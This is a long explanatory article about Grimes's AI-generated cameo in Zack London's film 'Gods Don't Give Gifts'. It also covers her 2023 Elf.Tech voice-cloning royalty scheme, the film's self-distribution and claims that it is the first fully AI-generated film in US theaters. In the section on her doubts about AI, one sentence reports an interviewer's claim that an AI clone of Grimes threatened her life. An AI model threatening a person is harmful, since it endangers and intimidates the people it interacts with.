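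The mention of athletes and musicians is the most plausible part, because they are famous and busy, and many of them can't act on camera. A session at home takes little of their time and spares them travel, costumes and weeks of rehearsal, and the producer gets a recognizable face for the poster. Popular AI adds that producers who can generate the physical part of a role may book actors for fewer days on set, but cautions that one film is little evidence of how many jobs might change.

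The economics may be less attractive when the performer charges a fee. A celebrity's fee is mostly for the name, so a shorter session may not reduce it much. Grimes provided her likeness for free, so her case doesn't show what others would charge. A famous face is also harder to generate convincingly than an invented one like the street preacher's, because fans who have watched Grimes for more than a decade will notice if her smile is wrong. She appears only briefly and wears a mask, so the film is a weak test of whether a generated likeness would be convincing in a longer part.

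Other stars are taking roles in films that rely on AI. Tangermann (2026) covered one such film in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin*, two months before Grimes's casting became public. Gal Gadot's role supports Fable's prediction only if the filmmakers also generate her face and movements. If she acted on camera and they generated only her surroundings, she gave the physical performance that Grimes left to the model.

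## What Grimes did with AI before this film

Grimes let strangers use a copy of her voice three years before she let London use her face in this film. She has also warned that AI could lead to a military disaster, and she removed AI-generated dancers from one of her music videos. Writers who mocked her casting treated it as predictable. That view fits her record up to 2023 better than it fits what she has said since.

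### The avatar and the lullaby

Grimes was interested in AI before she worked with AI tools. In 2018 she released "We Appreciate Power", which the introduction to Interview's *This Is A Bigger Deal Than Jesus* (2026) describes as dedicated to humanity's future AI overlords.

In 2020 Grimes introduced WarNymph, a digital avatar she developed with her brother, Mac Boucher. She used it to help promote her album *Miss Anthropocene* while she was pregnant, so a digital body had stood in for hers well before Alda. WarNymph was made with conventional computer graphics, though, not a generative model.

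That year she also worked with the music startup Endel on an AI lullaby for her first child (Fortune, 2023). Neither project let other people use her voice or face in their own work.

### The 2023 offer

In April 2023 Grimes offered to split the royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with an AI version of her voice. Songs using unauthorized voice clones were already circulating, including a version of "Hey There Delilah" in Kanye West's voice. Grimes wrote on Twitter that she liked the idea of "open sourcing all art and killing copyright".

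She was calmer about it in March 2026, when she talked to the science fiction author Nnedi Okorafor for Interview magazine. She said musicians had been cloning each other's voices and suing each other, and her response was "Whatever, use my voice, you can be Grimes." She called the offer an economic experiment. She also said copyright is important but could change a great deal.

In 2024, 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, took the opposite position in an open letter calling for an end to an "assault on human creativity" (Herrera, 2026, *Grimes says AI can make music*). Grimes told the same conference audience that sharing her voice was a way to feel free when people were cloning voices anyway. An artist who expects to lose control of her voice may prefer to charge for its use, but this works only if users choose the paid version over free copies.

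### How Elf.Tech worked

The paid version was Elf.Tech, a website Grimes announced on 30 April 2023 (Ross, 2023, *Grimes launches new software to mimic her voice, offers 50% royalties*). She warned that it might be "imperfect" at first. Her partner was CreateSafe, a Los Angeles design and development studio (Music Business Worldwide, *Grimes launches AI project in partnership with development studio CreateSafe*).

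A user uploaded a recording of unaccompanied singing or sang directly into the site. The voice model, GrimesAI-1, returned the same performance in a voice like Grimes's, as an uncompressed WAV file. The user could then add instruments and mix the song in ordinary music software.

Tools of this kind usually work in three steps:

1. The software analyzes the recording to extract the words, the melody, the timing and the changes in loudness.
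2. It discards as much as it can of the singer's timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note.
3. A neural network trained on the target singer generates new audio with the extracted words and melody but the target's timbre.

The user therefore supplied the performance. If she came in late or sang the chorus without conviction, so did the imitation Grimes.

The training recordings included unprocessed vocals and vocals with effects such as reverb. According to TuneCore, which delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, all of them came from material that Grimes owns. If a record label had owned the recordings, as labels often do, it could have objected to their use.

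### Who had to approve a release

Users didn't need permission to make a song. Under the terms published by CreateSafe, they owned the new recording, and the terms gave GrimesAI-1 no share of the composition unless the song was a cover of one of Grimes's. Users could send a finished song to streaming services through Elf.Tech for $9.99 a year. Anyone who wanted to release it through a label or another distributor had to request approval and a license first. They also needed the rights to everything in the recording except the cloned voice, and neither Grimes nor CreateSafe accepted liability if they lacked those rights.

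TuneCore joined in a pilot partnership with stricter rules. Users had to take the vocal from the official site and credit GrimesAI as a main or featured artist. TuneCore refused covers of copyrighted songs and entirely AI-generated works. It also barred users from registering the songs with Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copies of a recording, probably because many unrelated songs might contain similar vocals. If a user broke the rules after release, the song would be removed.

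Grimes approved a set of conditions rather than each song. She could refuse a release on an outside label, but a song could come out through the usual channels without her having heard it.

### How the money was divided

A recorded song mainly earns master royalties, which go to the recording's owner, and publishing royalties, which go to the songwriters. CreateSafe asked users to share an "equal %" of the master royalties, which MusicRadar and others explained as half for Grimes and half for the user. In 2026 Grimes remembered the offer as a 50-50 split of publishing, but the written terms, which are better evidence, covered master royalties.

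As an illustration, suppose that one person writes and produces a song with the GrimesAI voice and releases it through Elf.Tech. In its first year it earns $1,000 in master royalties and $200 in publishing royalties:

- Grimes's side receives 50% × $1,000 = $500.
- The user receives $500 + $200 − $9.99 = $690.01.

Excluding publishing royalties, a user needs to earn $19.98 a year in master royalties to cover the $9.99 annual fee, because half of those royalties go to Grimes. That is about 5,000 streams at an assumed $0.004 per stream. Most songs earn far less than this. It is unclear whether CreateSafe took part of Grimes's half.

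The split on TuneCore was 50% no matter how little of the song used the voice, so a producer who used one cloned phrase in a five-minute instrumental owed the same share as one who used the voice throughout. The rule is crude, but it avoided arguments about how much Grimes's voice contributed to a song.

The agreement also covered music sold as blockchain tokens. The user had to add a digital wallet called GrimesAI.eth when creating the token, so that Grimes would also receive a share of resales.

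### What people made with it

The New York Times reported that by 24 May 2023, less than four weeks after the launch, users had generated more than 15,000 vocal tracks and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. That is about one song for every 50 vocal tracks. Much of the use was probably play, with no plan to release anything, and one song may also need many attempts.

In January 2024, the DJ 3LAU released a song that combined GrimesAI with an AI version of his own music. *These AI models made a song, and it's actually a banger* (Sternlicht, 2024) praised the result. No GrimesAI song is known to have become a major hit, and it is unclear how much the songs earned in total.

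Grimes told Okorafor in March 2026 that her side was publishing a white paper on the scheme, which she called "a pretty good business model". Earnings figures in that paper would be the best test of her claim, because the early counts show only that people wanted to try the voice.

### Doubts, and an album about AI

At the time of *BASE REALITY*, an undated Pirate Wires interview, Grimes was also building an AI clone of herself that did more than sing. The interviewer said the clone had already threatened Grimes's life.

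She then largely withdrew from music. Stereogum's *Grimes Teases New Album Psy Opera* reported that she had apparently nearly retired to pursue AI, but Grimes told Okorafor she had stepped back because, after years of trouble in public and at home, she meant to be a stay-at-home mother.

When Okorafor asked Grimes about generative AI in her music, Grimes replied, "I actually don't use it in my music." Most of her earlier work with AI fits that answer, because other people made the GrimesAI songs. The exception she named on the new album, *Psy Opera*, is "Deepseek", which has some lyrics by the Chinese AI model of that name. Outsiders can't check whether she used AI on the rest of the album, but she did volunteer that exception.

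Grimes described making pictures in Midjourney, the image generator London uses, as an unprofessional "side quest". She had also planned to use AI in a music video but dropped the generated dancers, though she thought the video looked much worse without them. She considers dance a fundamental form of human expression and didn't want to discourage people from learning it.

That conversation took place on 6 March, ten days before her exchange with London on X. Her reason for removing the dancers is hard to reconcile with a role in which a model generates all her movements, because people also spend years learning to act with their bodies. She might answer that no dancer lost a job to Alda and that the model replaced only her own physical performance. But another actor could have played the aristocrat on camera, and the worry about discouraging people applies to actors too.

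She also told Okorafor that AI art had moved her only when an AI wrote poetically or described its own experience, and added, "I don't care about humans using generative AI." If she meant that the art people make with it doesn't interest her, London's videos were an exception.

Her larger fears are about AI's military uses and safety. She called AI the most dangerous thing that will ever happen, and complained that for six years people had ignored her warnings about a military disaster. But she wants people who dislike AI to get involved, because she thinks their refusal leaves the field to less careful developers. She also believes AI models are conscious, though she jokes that she may have "AI psychosis". She is working on *First Contact*, a documentary about machine consciousness.

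Vice reported that Grimes said AI art can innovate but also called it "too slop oriented at the moment". Slop is a common insult for careless, mass-produced AI content. At the June conference, she urged musicians to think of themselves as philosophers and poets, and said few people can write something truly new.

In August she released "Miku-Maxxing" with the Japanese producer SatapanP and Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer whose software sings lyrics and melodies that users enter. She said in Hypebae's *Grimes Is "All Too Human"* that people want honest art, which is "very hard to achieve with digital characters", but by November she was promoting such a character.

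*Psy Opera* is a concept album about the possibility that AI will drive humanity extinct. Stereogum's *Grimes Releases "Accelerando" From New AI-Inspired (But Not AI-Generated) Album 'Psy Opera'* (2026) reported in October that 70 people had worked on its trailer over many months. Grimes asked people not to mislabel the team's work, apparently because some had thought it was AI-generated. London defends his film similarly, although its images are AI-generated.

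"Deepseek" came out on 20 November, two weeks after the casting news. Its first line is "If I were alive, I'd resent you." By then Grimes had argued online with Elon Musk, her former partner, over Claudia, an AI-generated influencer he was promoting. According to Stereogum's *Grimes Shares AI-Assisted Song* (2026), she said she was a fan of Claudia but objected to sexualizing an AI, which she described as an alien creature rather than a woman. Her complaint was about how people treat the AI, whereas most objections to AI films are about the people it might replace.

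### Two ways to license herself

The 2023 and 2026 arrangements both depended on her consent, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Elf.Tech, 2023 | *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Anyone who registered | The makers of one film |
| What she licensed | The sound of her voice | Her likeness |
| Who performed the vocals | The user | Grimes |
| Her part in the work | Usually none | Recorded the lines, helped design the mask |
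| Payment | Half of the master royalties | None for the likeness |

The film gave her more influence over the result, since she knew who the director was and what her character would say.

Grimes's earlier demand for half would make little sense for a film, so her willingness to forgo payment is less odd than it looks. If *Gods Don't Give Gifts* brought its makers a hypothetical $1 million, TuneCore's 50% rule would give Grimes $500,000 for one scene and leave the rest to a crew of about 31 and everyone else with a claim. The equal split suited a producer working alone, whose song might depend on Grimes's famous voice.

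The publicity also came at a useful time for Grimes. Fable announced her part on 5 November, between the release of "Accelerando" in October and the two singles later in November. There is no evidence that anyone planned the timing, but she was returning after six years without an album and had reasons to want the attention. Elf.Tech promoted her too, though it depended on strangers to make songs that people wanted to hear.

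### How the music press received her casting

Stereogum mocked the news, starting with the "Of Course" in its headline. Tom Breihan wrote that readers would "not be shocked to learn that Grimes is involved". He called the trailer incomprehensible, introduced her clip with mock excitement and asked whether AI had enhanced her acting or she was "*just that good*". Most of his scorn was for AI films, and especially for the press release. He treated Grimes as the obvious person to appear in an AI film, but didn't mention that she had spent part of the year saying she kept generative AI out of her music.

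mxdwn Movies, the film site of a music publication, reported the casting with little comment, apart from a remark that her cameo would be "completely generated of course". It introduced her as a musician and Musk's ex-girlfriend.

Dellinger, at the technology site Gizmodo, was no kinder, calling Grimes an AI art booster, "or at least optimist", and describing her cameo as bait for people who spend too much time on X. "Optimist" is fair, since she uses the word for herself.

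Her casting doesn't seem to have hurt her with music writers. Stereogum had written in October that her voice on "Accelerando" was a reminder of why she became so famous. Two weeks after Breihan's article, the site was more receptive to "Deepseek", a song with AI-written lyrics, than it had been to the AI-generated film, and called the lyrics "chilling stuff".

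## How the film was brought to theaters

Fable is releasing *Gods Don't Give Gifts* without an outside distributor. Before the wide release on 22 January 2027, it has to persuade exhibitors, the companies that own or run theaters, to book a film that some of their customers will object to. It is following the example of *Iron Lung*, a horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach released himself in early 2026.

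### The R rating

The Motion Picture Association had rated the film R by 12 October, when Spake called it the first AI film to get an MPA rating. Films that used some AI already had ratings, so he presumably meant fully AI-generated ones. Few of those have needed a rating, because their makers usually put them online.

Film ratings are voluntary in the United States. A producer submits the film and pays a fee, and a board of parents watches it and votes on a rating. Fable could have released the film without a rating, but many large theater chains are reluctant to book unrated films, so producers who want a wide release normally get one. The board considers content such as violence, language and sex, and does not decide whether AI images belong in theaters.

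Fable may sell fewer tickets with an R rating, because a teenager who follows London online may not want to bring a parent who has never heard of him.

### The trailer and the billboards

By early November the trailer was playing in theaters as well as online, Takahashi reported.

Saatchi's figure of 16 million views mixes different kinds of viewing. X counts a view after two seconds if at least half of the video is visible, and Instagram counts every time a video starts, including replays. Both start videos automatically as people scroll, so the 16 million may include many people who barely noticed the trailer. It also includes people who disliked it, such as Breihan, who wrote in Stereogum that the trailer made him want to "call in sick for the rest of the day".

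The trailer's screenings in theaters are more encouraging for Fable, even though far fewer people will have seen it there. Those viewers had already left home and bought a movie ticket, and at least some exhibitors were willing to show it to them. But an exhibitor risks much less by showing a two-minute trailer than by giving a feature a screen for the whole evening.

gen-ai.news' *AI Movie ‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026), a summary of an IndieWire report, presented the Times Square billboards as part of a serious awards campaign, and quoted London's view that it would be "disingenuous to write it all off" as a stunt. Spake had likewise listed billboards among Fable's Oscar plans, so the advertising was probably aimed at Academy members and journalists as well as ticket buyers.

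This would help explain why the billboards were in New York's Times Square when the only December run Fable ended up with was in Los Angeles. The billboards are poor evidence of a large marketing budget, because digital screens there rotate between many advertisers and a short booking can be fairly cheap.

### Releasing the film without a distributor

Stereogum wrote that London is distributing the film independently, while other coverage names Fable as the distributor. Either way, the film's makers are also selling it to theaters.

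A distributor would normally persuade theaters to book the film, pay for the advertising and collect the money. Theaters keep roughly half of what they take for tickets. The distributor deducts its fee and its marketing costs from the other half, and the producer gets what remains. In an invented example, a film sells $1 million of tickets, the marketing costs $200,000 and a distributor would charge a fee of 25%:

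- With a distributor, the producer receives $500,000 − $125,000 − $200,000 = $175,000.
- Without one, the producer receives $500,000 − $200,000 = $300,000.

A producer who releases a film alone also takes on the risk of a loss that a distributor would usually absorb. If the same film sold only $200,000 of tickets, the theaters would pass on $100,000, half of what the marketing cost.

Fable also has less bargaining power than a distributor would. When a major studio asks a chain to show a small film, the chain has reason to stay on good terms because the studio can offer it a much bigger one a month later. Fable has no other film that theaters need, so it offers them London's audience. "Zack has over a billion views," Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview relayed by Inquisitr. London now has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, about three times the online following that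 The Irish Times reported in 2024. His fans include Elon Musk and film director Daniel Kwan.

The billion views are less useful to an exhibitor than they sound. They amount to more than 600 per Instagram follower, so many must come from repeat viewing, other platforms or people who never followed him. The videos were also free to watch, and most views lasted a minute or two.

Fischbach turned down distributors' offers for *Iron Lung*, but it is unclear whether Fable received any. Fable may also have turned down offers, or it may have released the film itself because no distributor would release it on acceptable terms.

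### A week in North Hollywood

The film opened on 4 December at Laemmle's NoHo 7, a seven-screen theater in North Hollywood, and runs through 10 December. Laemmle is a small Los Angeles chain known for independent and foreign films. Fable booked the week as a qualifying run, a short engagement that meets the Academy's conditions for entering a film.

A small opening also has commercial advantages. It costs little, lets critics see the film in a theater and gives Fable sales figures to show exhibitors before January. Those figures could look very good, because the film trade often compares releases by average takings per theater. A film that sells out a single theater can beat a national hit on that measure, as exhibitors know. Many people in Los Angeles also have a professional interest in seeing an AI film, so a busy week in North Hollywood would be weak evidence of demand elsewhere.

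The six-week gap before the wide release is also risky, because if the first audiences dislike the film, they can tell others before most people can buy a ticket.

On 6 December the opening weekend wasn't over, so there could be no complete count of its ticket sales. Even a sold-out week would bring in little money. Assuming one auditorium with 100 seats, five showings a day and $14 a ticket, the most the film could take is:

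100 seats × 5 showings × 7 days = 3,500 tickets

3,500 tickets × $14 = $49,000

The real limit depends on the auditorium's size and the number of showings, but it is tiny by Hollywood standards. The trade site Deadline projected that the new *Hunger Games* film would make $21 million that weekend, according to Inquisitr.

Such competition is one good reason to wait until late January for the wide release. Chains give most of their screens to the big holiday films in December and have more room for unusual films once attendance for those drops. *Iron Lung* opened at a similar time of year, on 30 January.

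### The pitch to exhibitors

The NoHo 7 is the only theater confirmed by name. According to Inquisitr, The Hollywood Reporter wrote that some big chains had said they would play the film in January. Inquisitr did not name the chains or give the number of theaters. By one common definition, a wide release needs at least 600 theaters.

A chain that promises to play a film might book it at every location or at only a handful in large cities, and might give it a whole screen or one late showing a day. Exhibitors often settle these details only shortly before the opening, and they can cut showings after a poor first weekend.

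Fable presents the film to exhibitors as animation. Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that the company chose that label because the film feels more natural in that category and the first phase of the release is about making exhibitors comfortable. He tells skeptical exhibitors that the film is "human-made", with a human narrative and a human team.

The animation label is useful because exhibitors regularly book animated films and nobody expects to see actors' bodies in one. But American audiences mostly associate animation with families, and this is an R-rated anthology. Inquisitr noted that in it a man and a mollusk fight to the death in a virtual world. Theaters can call the film whatever they like, but the Academy refused in November to treat it as animation, which gives doubtful exhibitors an easy reason to reject the label.

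"Human-made" is harder to defend. It fairly describes the script, the voices and the editing, but the main objection to the film is about the images, which models generated. An exhibitor who booked the film because of that phrase and then faced complaints about AI might feel misled.

London seems less inclined to play down the technology. He told The Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't want to hide the use of AI, though he complained that talking about it "sucks all the air out of the room". Cheng wrote that the film fully embraces its AI label, unlike studio productions that use AI for effects or behind the scenes. It would be difficult for Fable to avoid the label, since the film got most of its press coverage for being AI-generated, so Saatchi has to reassure exhibitors about the use of AI.

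Exhibitors have some reason to be nervous. In February 2026 AMC, the largest US theater chain, declined to show *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI-generated short by Igor Alferov. The short had won a festival of AI animation, and the prize included two weeks in theaters across the country. Screenvision, which sells preshow advertising for several chains, had planned to show it before films. After people complained online, AMC said it had played no part in the plan and its theaters would not participate, but it didn't argue against AI filmmaking in general.

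AMC could book London's feature without contradicting itself, because everyone in the audience will have chosen to see it, whereas Alferov's short would have played to people who had paid to see something else. But the episode shows how quickly a chain may back out once customers complain, and London's film has attracted far more attention than Alferov's short.

### The *Iron Lung* model

*Iron Lung* is based on David Szymanski's 2022 video game about a convict who pilots a small submarine through an ocean of blood. Fischbach wrote and directed the film and plays the lead. Films Gone Wild's *First-Time Filmmaker Markiplier Opens Iron Lung on 2,500 Screens Without a Distributor* reported that he shot it in 35 days, finished in the spring of 2023 and then did almost all the postproduction himself. The film cost about $3 million.

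Distributors wanted the film, but they offered less than Fischbach believed his audience could bring in. "I can bet on myself for this one," he said. He had already sold out theaters on tour, so he knew his fans would pay to go to one.

He originally planned to show the film in only a few theaters. Tampere University's *From Tiny Indie Game to Horror Film Hit* traces its growth from 50 to 100 theaters, to a thousand across the US, and then to more than 4,000 worldwide, including eight in Finland. The figure of 2,500 screens in the Films Gone Wild headline probably reflects a different stage or a narrower count. Fans called their local theaters to request the film, and some wrote call scripts for each other to use.

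This worked because it reduced the exhibitors' risk. A theater manager who gets 40 calls about an unknown film can put one showing on sale and see how it sells. If it sells out days in advance, the manager can easily decide to add a second, and other managers in the chain can see the sales. TCU Schieffer College's *Schieffer Faculty Expert Breaks Down Iron Lung’s Box Office Disruption* credits that film's success largely to followers who increased advance sales and asked theaters for screenings. The Regal chain eventually helped promote it with a national blood drive and themed popcorn buckets.

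*Iron Lung* made about $18 million in the US and Canada in its first weekend, six times its budget. After theaters kept roughly half, the rest would have covered the budget about three times over.

Takahashi reported that the release of *Iron Lung* inspired the strategy for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, and Saatchi has compared the two films' commercial prospects. So far, Fable has copied the self-distribution but not much else. *Iron Lung*'s release expanded before the film opened nationwide, while London's film opened in a single theater and will then be off screens for six weeks. Fischbach had almost no marketing budget, while Fable paid for billboards. Fischbach's fans also did much of the work of persuading theaters, which Saatchi is now doing himself. The comparison would be much stronger if London's followers started calling theaters in January.

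Curry Barker and Kane Parsons, the other YouTubers in Cheng's comparison, both released their films through established companies. Universal's Focus Features bought Barker's horror film *Obsession* after its festival premiere in Toronto in 2025. The studio A24 backed and released Parsons's *Backrooms*, which grew out of his online videos. Their success is evidence that a YouTube audience will go to a theater, but weaker evidence that a filmmaker can get a film into theaters alone, because experienced distributors handled the bookings and paid for the advertising.

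### What the same rate would mean for London

A rough estimate shows how much depends on the size of London's audience. Fischbach has about 38 million YouTube subscribers, according to Briefly's *A First-Time Filmmaker Is Opening His Movie on 2,500 Screens*. With an assumed ticket price of $13, the opening weekend of *Iron Lung* works out as follows:

$18 million ÷ $13 ≈ 1.38 million tickets

1.38 million tickets ÷ 38 million subscribers ≈ 0.036 tickets per subscriber

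That is about one ticket for every 27 subscribers. Applying the same rate to London's Instagram following gives:

0.036 × 1.5 million followers ≈ 55,000 tickets

55,000 tickets × $13 ≈ $710,000

The ticket price hardly affects the final figure, because a higher price reduces the number of tickets in the first step but increases the money per ticket in the last step.

A $710,000 weekend would be respectable for a film made by about 31 people, but it wouldn't support a wide release. If 600 theaters sold 55,000 tickets between them, each would sell about 90 over the whole weekend. With 12 showings per theater, the average audience would be seven or eight people. If *Iron Lung* had 2,500 screens, it sold about 550 tickets per screen. London's film could match that average on only about 100 screens.

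It would not pay for the film either. Fable would keep about $355,000 after the theaters' share, before marketing. The earlier upper estimate of the film's labor cost was $2.4 million. To earn that back from theaters alone, Fable would need to sell about $4.8 million of tickets, or roughly one ticket for every four of London's Instagram followers. If the labor cost was half as much, it would need to sell one for every eight. Later weeks, foreign theaters and streaming could bring in more money, and Fable may also value the film as an advertisement for its technology.

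The rate could easily be wrong for London, and most of the reasons suggest it is too high. Fischbach spent more than a decade making long videos in which he talks to his viewers, and many feel they know him, while London's followers mostly know his characters and style. Following an Instagram account also takes only one tap. Some *Iron Lung* tickets went to fans of the game who had never subscribed to Fischbach, so ticket sales overstate his subscribers' interest in the film.

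Followers also need a theater nearby. Both men have audiences around the world, but the $18 million came only from the US and Canada. If a smaller share of London's followers live there, he would sell fewer tickets in January even if his followers were just as loyal.

The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out London's audience on YouTube and other platforms, though many of those people probably follow him on Instagram too, and anyone who buys a ticket to see Grimes or to find out what a feature-length AI film looks like. Curiosity could matter a good deal on the first weekend, when the film is a novelty and its quality can have little effect on ticket sales.

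## Whether it is the first fully AI-generated film in US theaters

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is not the first fully AI-generated feature, and probably not the first to sell tickets to the public in a US theater. *Stardust Future*, which its makers also described as entirely AI-generated, opened almost a year earlier in the same small Los Angeles chain. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has a better claim to being the first booked for a full week. If its January release goes ahead as planned, it will very probably be the first to play across the country.

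### How reporters worded the claim

Takahashi called the film "the first AI film to come to theaters", and *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) used much the same wording. Taken literally, both claims are wrong, because at least one AI-generated feature had a theatrical release in Asia earlier in 2026. Stereogum was more careful, noting that AI films had screened in other countries and calling this one "apparently" the first to get a US theatrical release.

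CBS News limited the claim to a "major" release. According to Inquisitr, The Hollywood Reporter also used "major" and added "as far as anyone can tell". The added caution is sensible because nobody keeps a complete record of AI films, and a small company can rent a theater for an evening without press coverage.

The meaning of "major" is less clear. The film opened in one theater and Fable released it itself, so the word can't refer to the number of theaters or to a major studio. It could refer to the publicity, which was far greater than any earlier AI feature got in the US, or to the wide release, which was still a plan on 6 December. Spake wrote in October that the film would be the first fully AI feature with a "general theatrical release" in the US, but that hasn't happened yet either.

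Filmmakers have been claiming firsts of this kind since 2023. The makers of *Window Seat*, *Where the Robots Grow*, *Stardust Future* and *Hell Grind* each billed their film as the first AI feature of some kind, and most worded the claim narrowly enough to exclude the others.

### Films with more generated material

London's film is fully AI-generated in the sense that AI generated every image. It would not meet a stricter standard that also required generated voices and sound. The bdnews24.com headline *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) avoids this problem because it refers only to imagery, but it is too loose, since it could also describe a studio film with a few generated shots.

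Hooroo Jackson, an American filmmaker, met the stricter standard for voices three years earlier. Hooroo Jackson's *Window Seat*, a page on his own website, gives a release date of 21 July 2023 and a length of 61 minutes for his film of that name, in which a technology executive meets his high school bully on a flight. Machine voices speak every line. Jackson assembled the film from more than 4,000 generated videos, which works out at less than a second of screen time for each:

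61 minutes × 60 = 3,660 seconds

3,660 seconds ÷ 4,000 videos ≈ 0.9 seconds per video

That fits what Jackson told Fletcher, who interviewed him for FilmInk magazine. Jackson said that in the summer of 2023 he would get a split second of usable footage before faces morphed or heads rolled off bodies. When one character's body split in half, he kept the shot and added the sound of a samurai sword.

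A review also supports the date Jackson gives. In *Window Seat*, published on 7 August, Ng (2023) called it the first entirely AI-generated film he had seen.

Jackson's *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* went further. AI generated all the images, voices, sound effects and music for this anime-style film, which runs just under 90 minutes and has 40 speaking parts. Jackson told Fletcher that he made it alone in six months for $405. He is credited as the writer, so even this film had a human script. *Hooroo Jackson's DreadClub*, another page on his site, dates the premiere to 3 and 4 July 2024 and mentions a streaming license, a Blu-ray and festival awards. By March 2026, when he announced *Strings*, he was on his sixth feature, according to *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film*, a press release carried by the broadcaster WBOC.

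*Where the Robots Grow*, a family film about robots who farm a distant planet, followed on 17 October 2024. Plex's page for the film, *Where the Robots Grow*, lists it at 88 minutes, and Haldon (2024) noted in *'Where the Robots Grow' Video Review* that it was free on YouTube. Its makers billed it as the first original AI feature. A reader corrected this under Haldon's review, naming *DreadClub*, *Window Seat* and four other films.

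These films rule out any claim that London made the first AI feature, but not the claim about theaters, because none of the three is known to have had a US theatrical run. Neither is *Brainstare*, a Steve Balderson feature that his company announced in January 2026 in Dikenga Films' *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026).

### Feature length and theatrical runs

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' rules offer a convenient standard for length and release. According to its *317 Feature Films in Contention for 98th Academy Awards*, a feature must last more than 40 minutes and play for seven consecutive days in one commercial theater in any of six US metropolitan areas.

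Every serious rival runs for more than an hour, so length does little to decide the question, though it does exclude *Thanksgiving Day*, the short that AMC declined to show. Its director, Alferov, had expected it to be the first AI-generated film to run nationwide, according to PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026). Even if it had run nationwide, London's film could still have been the first feature.

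The seven-day rule matters more, but in ordinary usage a three-day run is also a theatrical release. As of 6 December, London's own film had not yet played for seven days.

### One-night showings and festivals

If one public showing counts as a theatrical release, *Our T2 Remake* reached US theaters before *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. It is a parody of *Terminator 2* that 50 artists made with AI. The ticket page, AI LA Events' *Our T2 Remake*, offered the public $18 tickets to a screening at the Landmark Nuart in Los Angeles on 6 March, and JoBlo's *An entirely AI-generated Terminator 2 remake crafted by 50 artists* (2024) confirms that the year was 2024. The organizers allowed 90 minutes for the film.

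There are two reasons to leave it out. The writer Baratunde, who attended, described it in *Hollywood's A.I. Judgment Day* as "almost entirely" AI-generated, while the publicity called it entirely AI-generated. The event was also more like a party in a rented hall than a release, with one showing, a question-and-answer session, a bar reserved for afterward, and ticket sales that went toward the cost of the venue.

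Rental alone is a poor reason to exclude a film, because independent filmmakers often rent a theater for a week and keep the ticket money. It is also unclear what terms Fable agreed with Laemmle. A better test is whether the theater put the film on its regular schedule, with tickets on sale to anyone. *Our T2 Remake* sold its tickets through an events page.

In June 2026, *Dreams of Violets* came close to being the first fully AI-generated film in US theaters. Ash Koosha's 74-minute film dramatizes the killing of Iranian civilians by government forces, and AI generated every image and person in it. It screened on 10 June at an AMC theater in New York as part of the Tribeca Festival. TheWrap called it the first fully AI-generated feature accepted by a major festival. Morningstar's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release, claimed that no other "live action"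 AI feature had been available to ticket buyers. "Live action" is an odd label for a film without live actors, but it excludes animated films from the comparison.

An AMC theater did show a fully AI-generated feature that evening, and festival audiences buy tickets. But the film industry normally treats a festival premiere as coming before a release, and distributors often go to festivals to decide whether to release a film at all.

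The startup Higgsfield AI used the term "theatrical release" most loosely. It invited people to the "first North American theatrical release" of its 95-minute *Hell Grind*, but the showing was at AI on the Lot, an industry event, and guests needed the host's approval to attend. If an approval-only showing counted as a theatrical release, almost any premiere would. The company had already promoted a premiere in Cannes that, as The A.V. Club pointed out, took place at an industry event separate from the festival.

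Higgsfield's next feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, is three minutes longer than London's. It cost $2 million, half of it for the use of AI models, and took four weeks to make, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). The company showed it to media and guests at the Glasshouse, a New York event space, according to The PR Net's *Higgsfield AI Premieres "The Cully Hill Boys"*. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies* covers movies that the television maker TCL had premiered in a real theater, Hollywood's Chinese Theater, but made for streaming.

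### Releases in Asia

The clearest earlier release abroad was in South Korea. Dunne, in *South Korea's first wholly AI-generated film hits theatres this month*, reported that *I'm PoPo*, a 64-minute film by the webtoon artist Kim Il-dong, would open in theaters there on 21 May 2026.

A few weeks earlier, China's National Film Administration had licensed the 90-minute *Sanxingdui: Future Memories*, made with ByteDance's video tools, for public screening, according to Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters* (April 2026). Regulators classed it as animation because they had no separate category for AI films. The license does not show that the film opened. The headline of RADII's *China's First AI-Generated Sci-Fi Film Hits Cinemas* implies that it did, but the article describes only the approval.

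In 2025, India's censors had certified *Love You*, a Kannada-language feature that its makers called AI-generated. These films don't contradict a claim limited to the United States, but they are a good reason to keep "US" in it.

### *Stardust Future*

The strongest rival for the title is *Stardust Future*, an 82-minute animated film by the artist Yi Zhou about the history of the universe from its origin to 2080. In October, Bubbleblabber's *Jeremy Renner to Star in 'Stardust Future'* (2025) reported that the film's creators were billing it as the first feature made entirely with AI and hoped to have it in theaters in November. It opened on 17 December 2025 at Laemmle's theater in Glendale, a few miles from the NoHo 7. Laemmle's listing, *Stardust Future*, offered tickets and advertised a discussion with Zhou after the 6 p.m. show.

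Unlike *Our T2 Remake*, *Stardust Future* passes the test, because a commercial theater listed it among its films and sold tickets to the public. A later version of the Laemmle page lists it as having played at Glendale, so the booking wasn't canceled.

It is unclear how long the film stayed in theaters. A copy of the Laemmle page saved on 18 December still had a prompt to choose a showtime, which may mean that there was a second day. But archives often date their copies in universal time, eight hours ahead of Los Angeles in winter, so the copy may have been saved on 17 December local time. MarketersMedia's *As Awards Season Heats Up, Filmmaker Yi Zhou Looks Ahead to 2026* (2026) called another film Zhou's "second Oscar-eligible project", which implies that *Stardust Future* was the first and had played for the seven days required for eligibility. But this is publicity, and there is no confirmation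 from the Academy.

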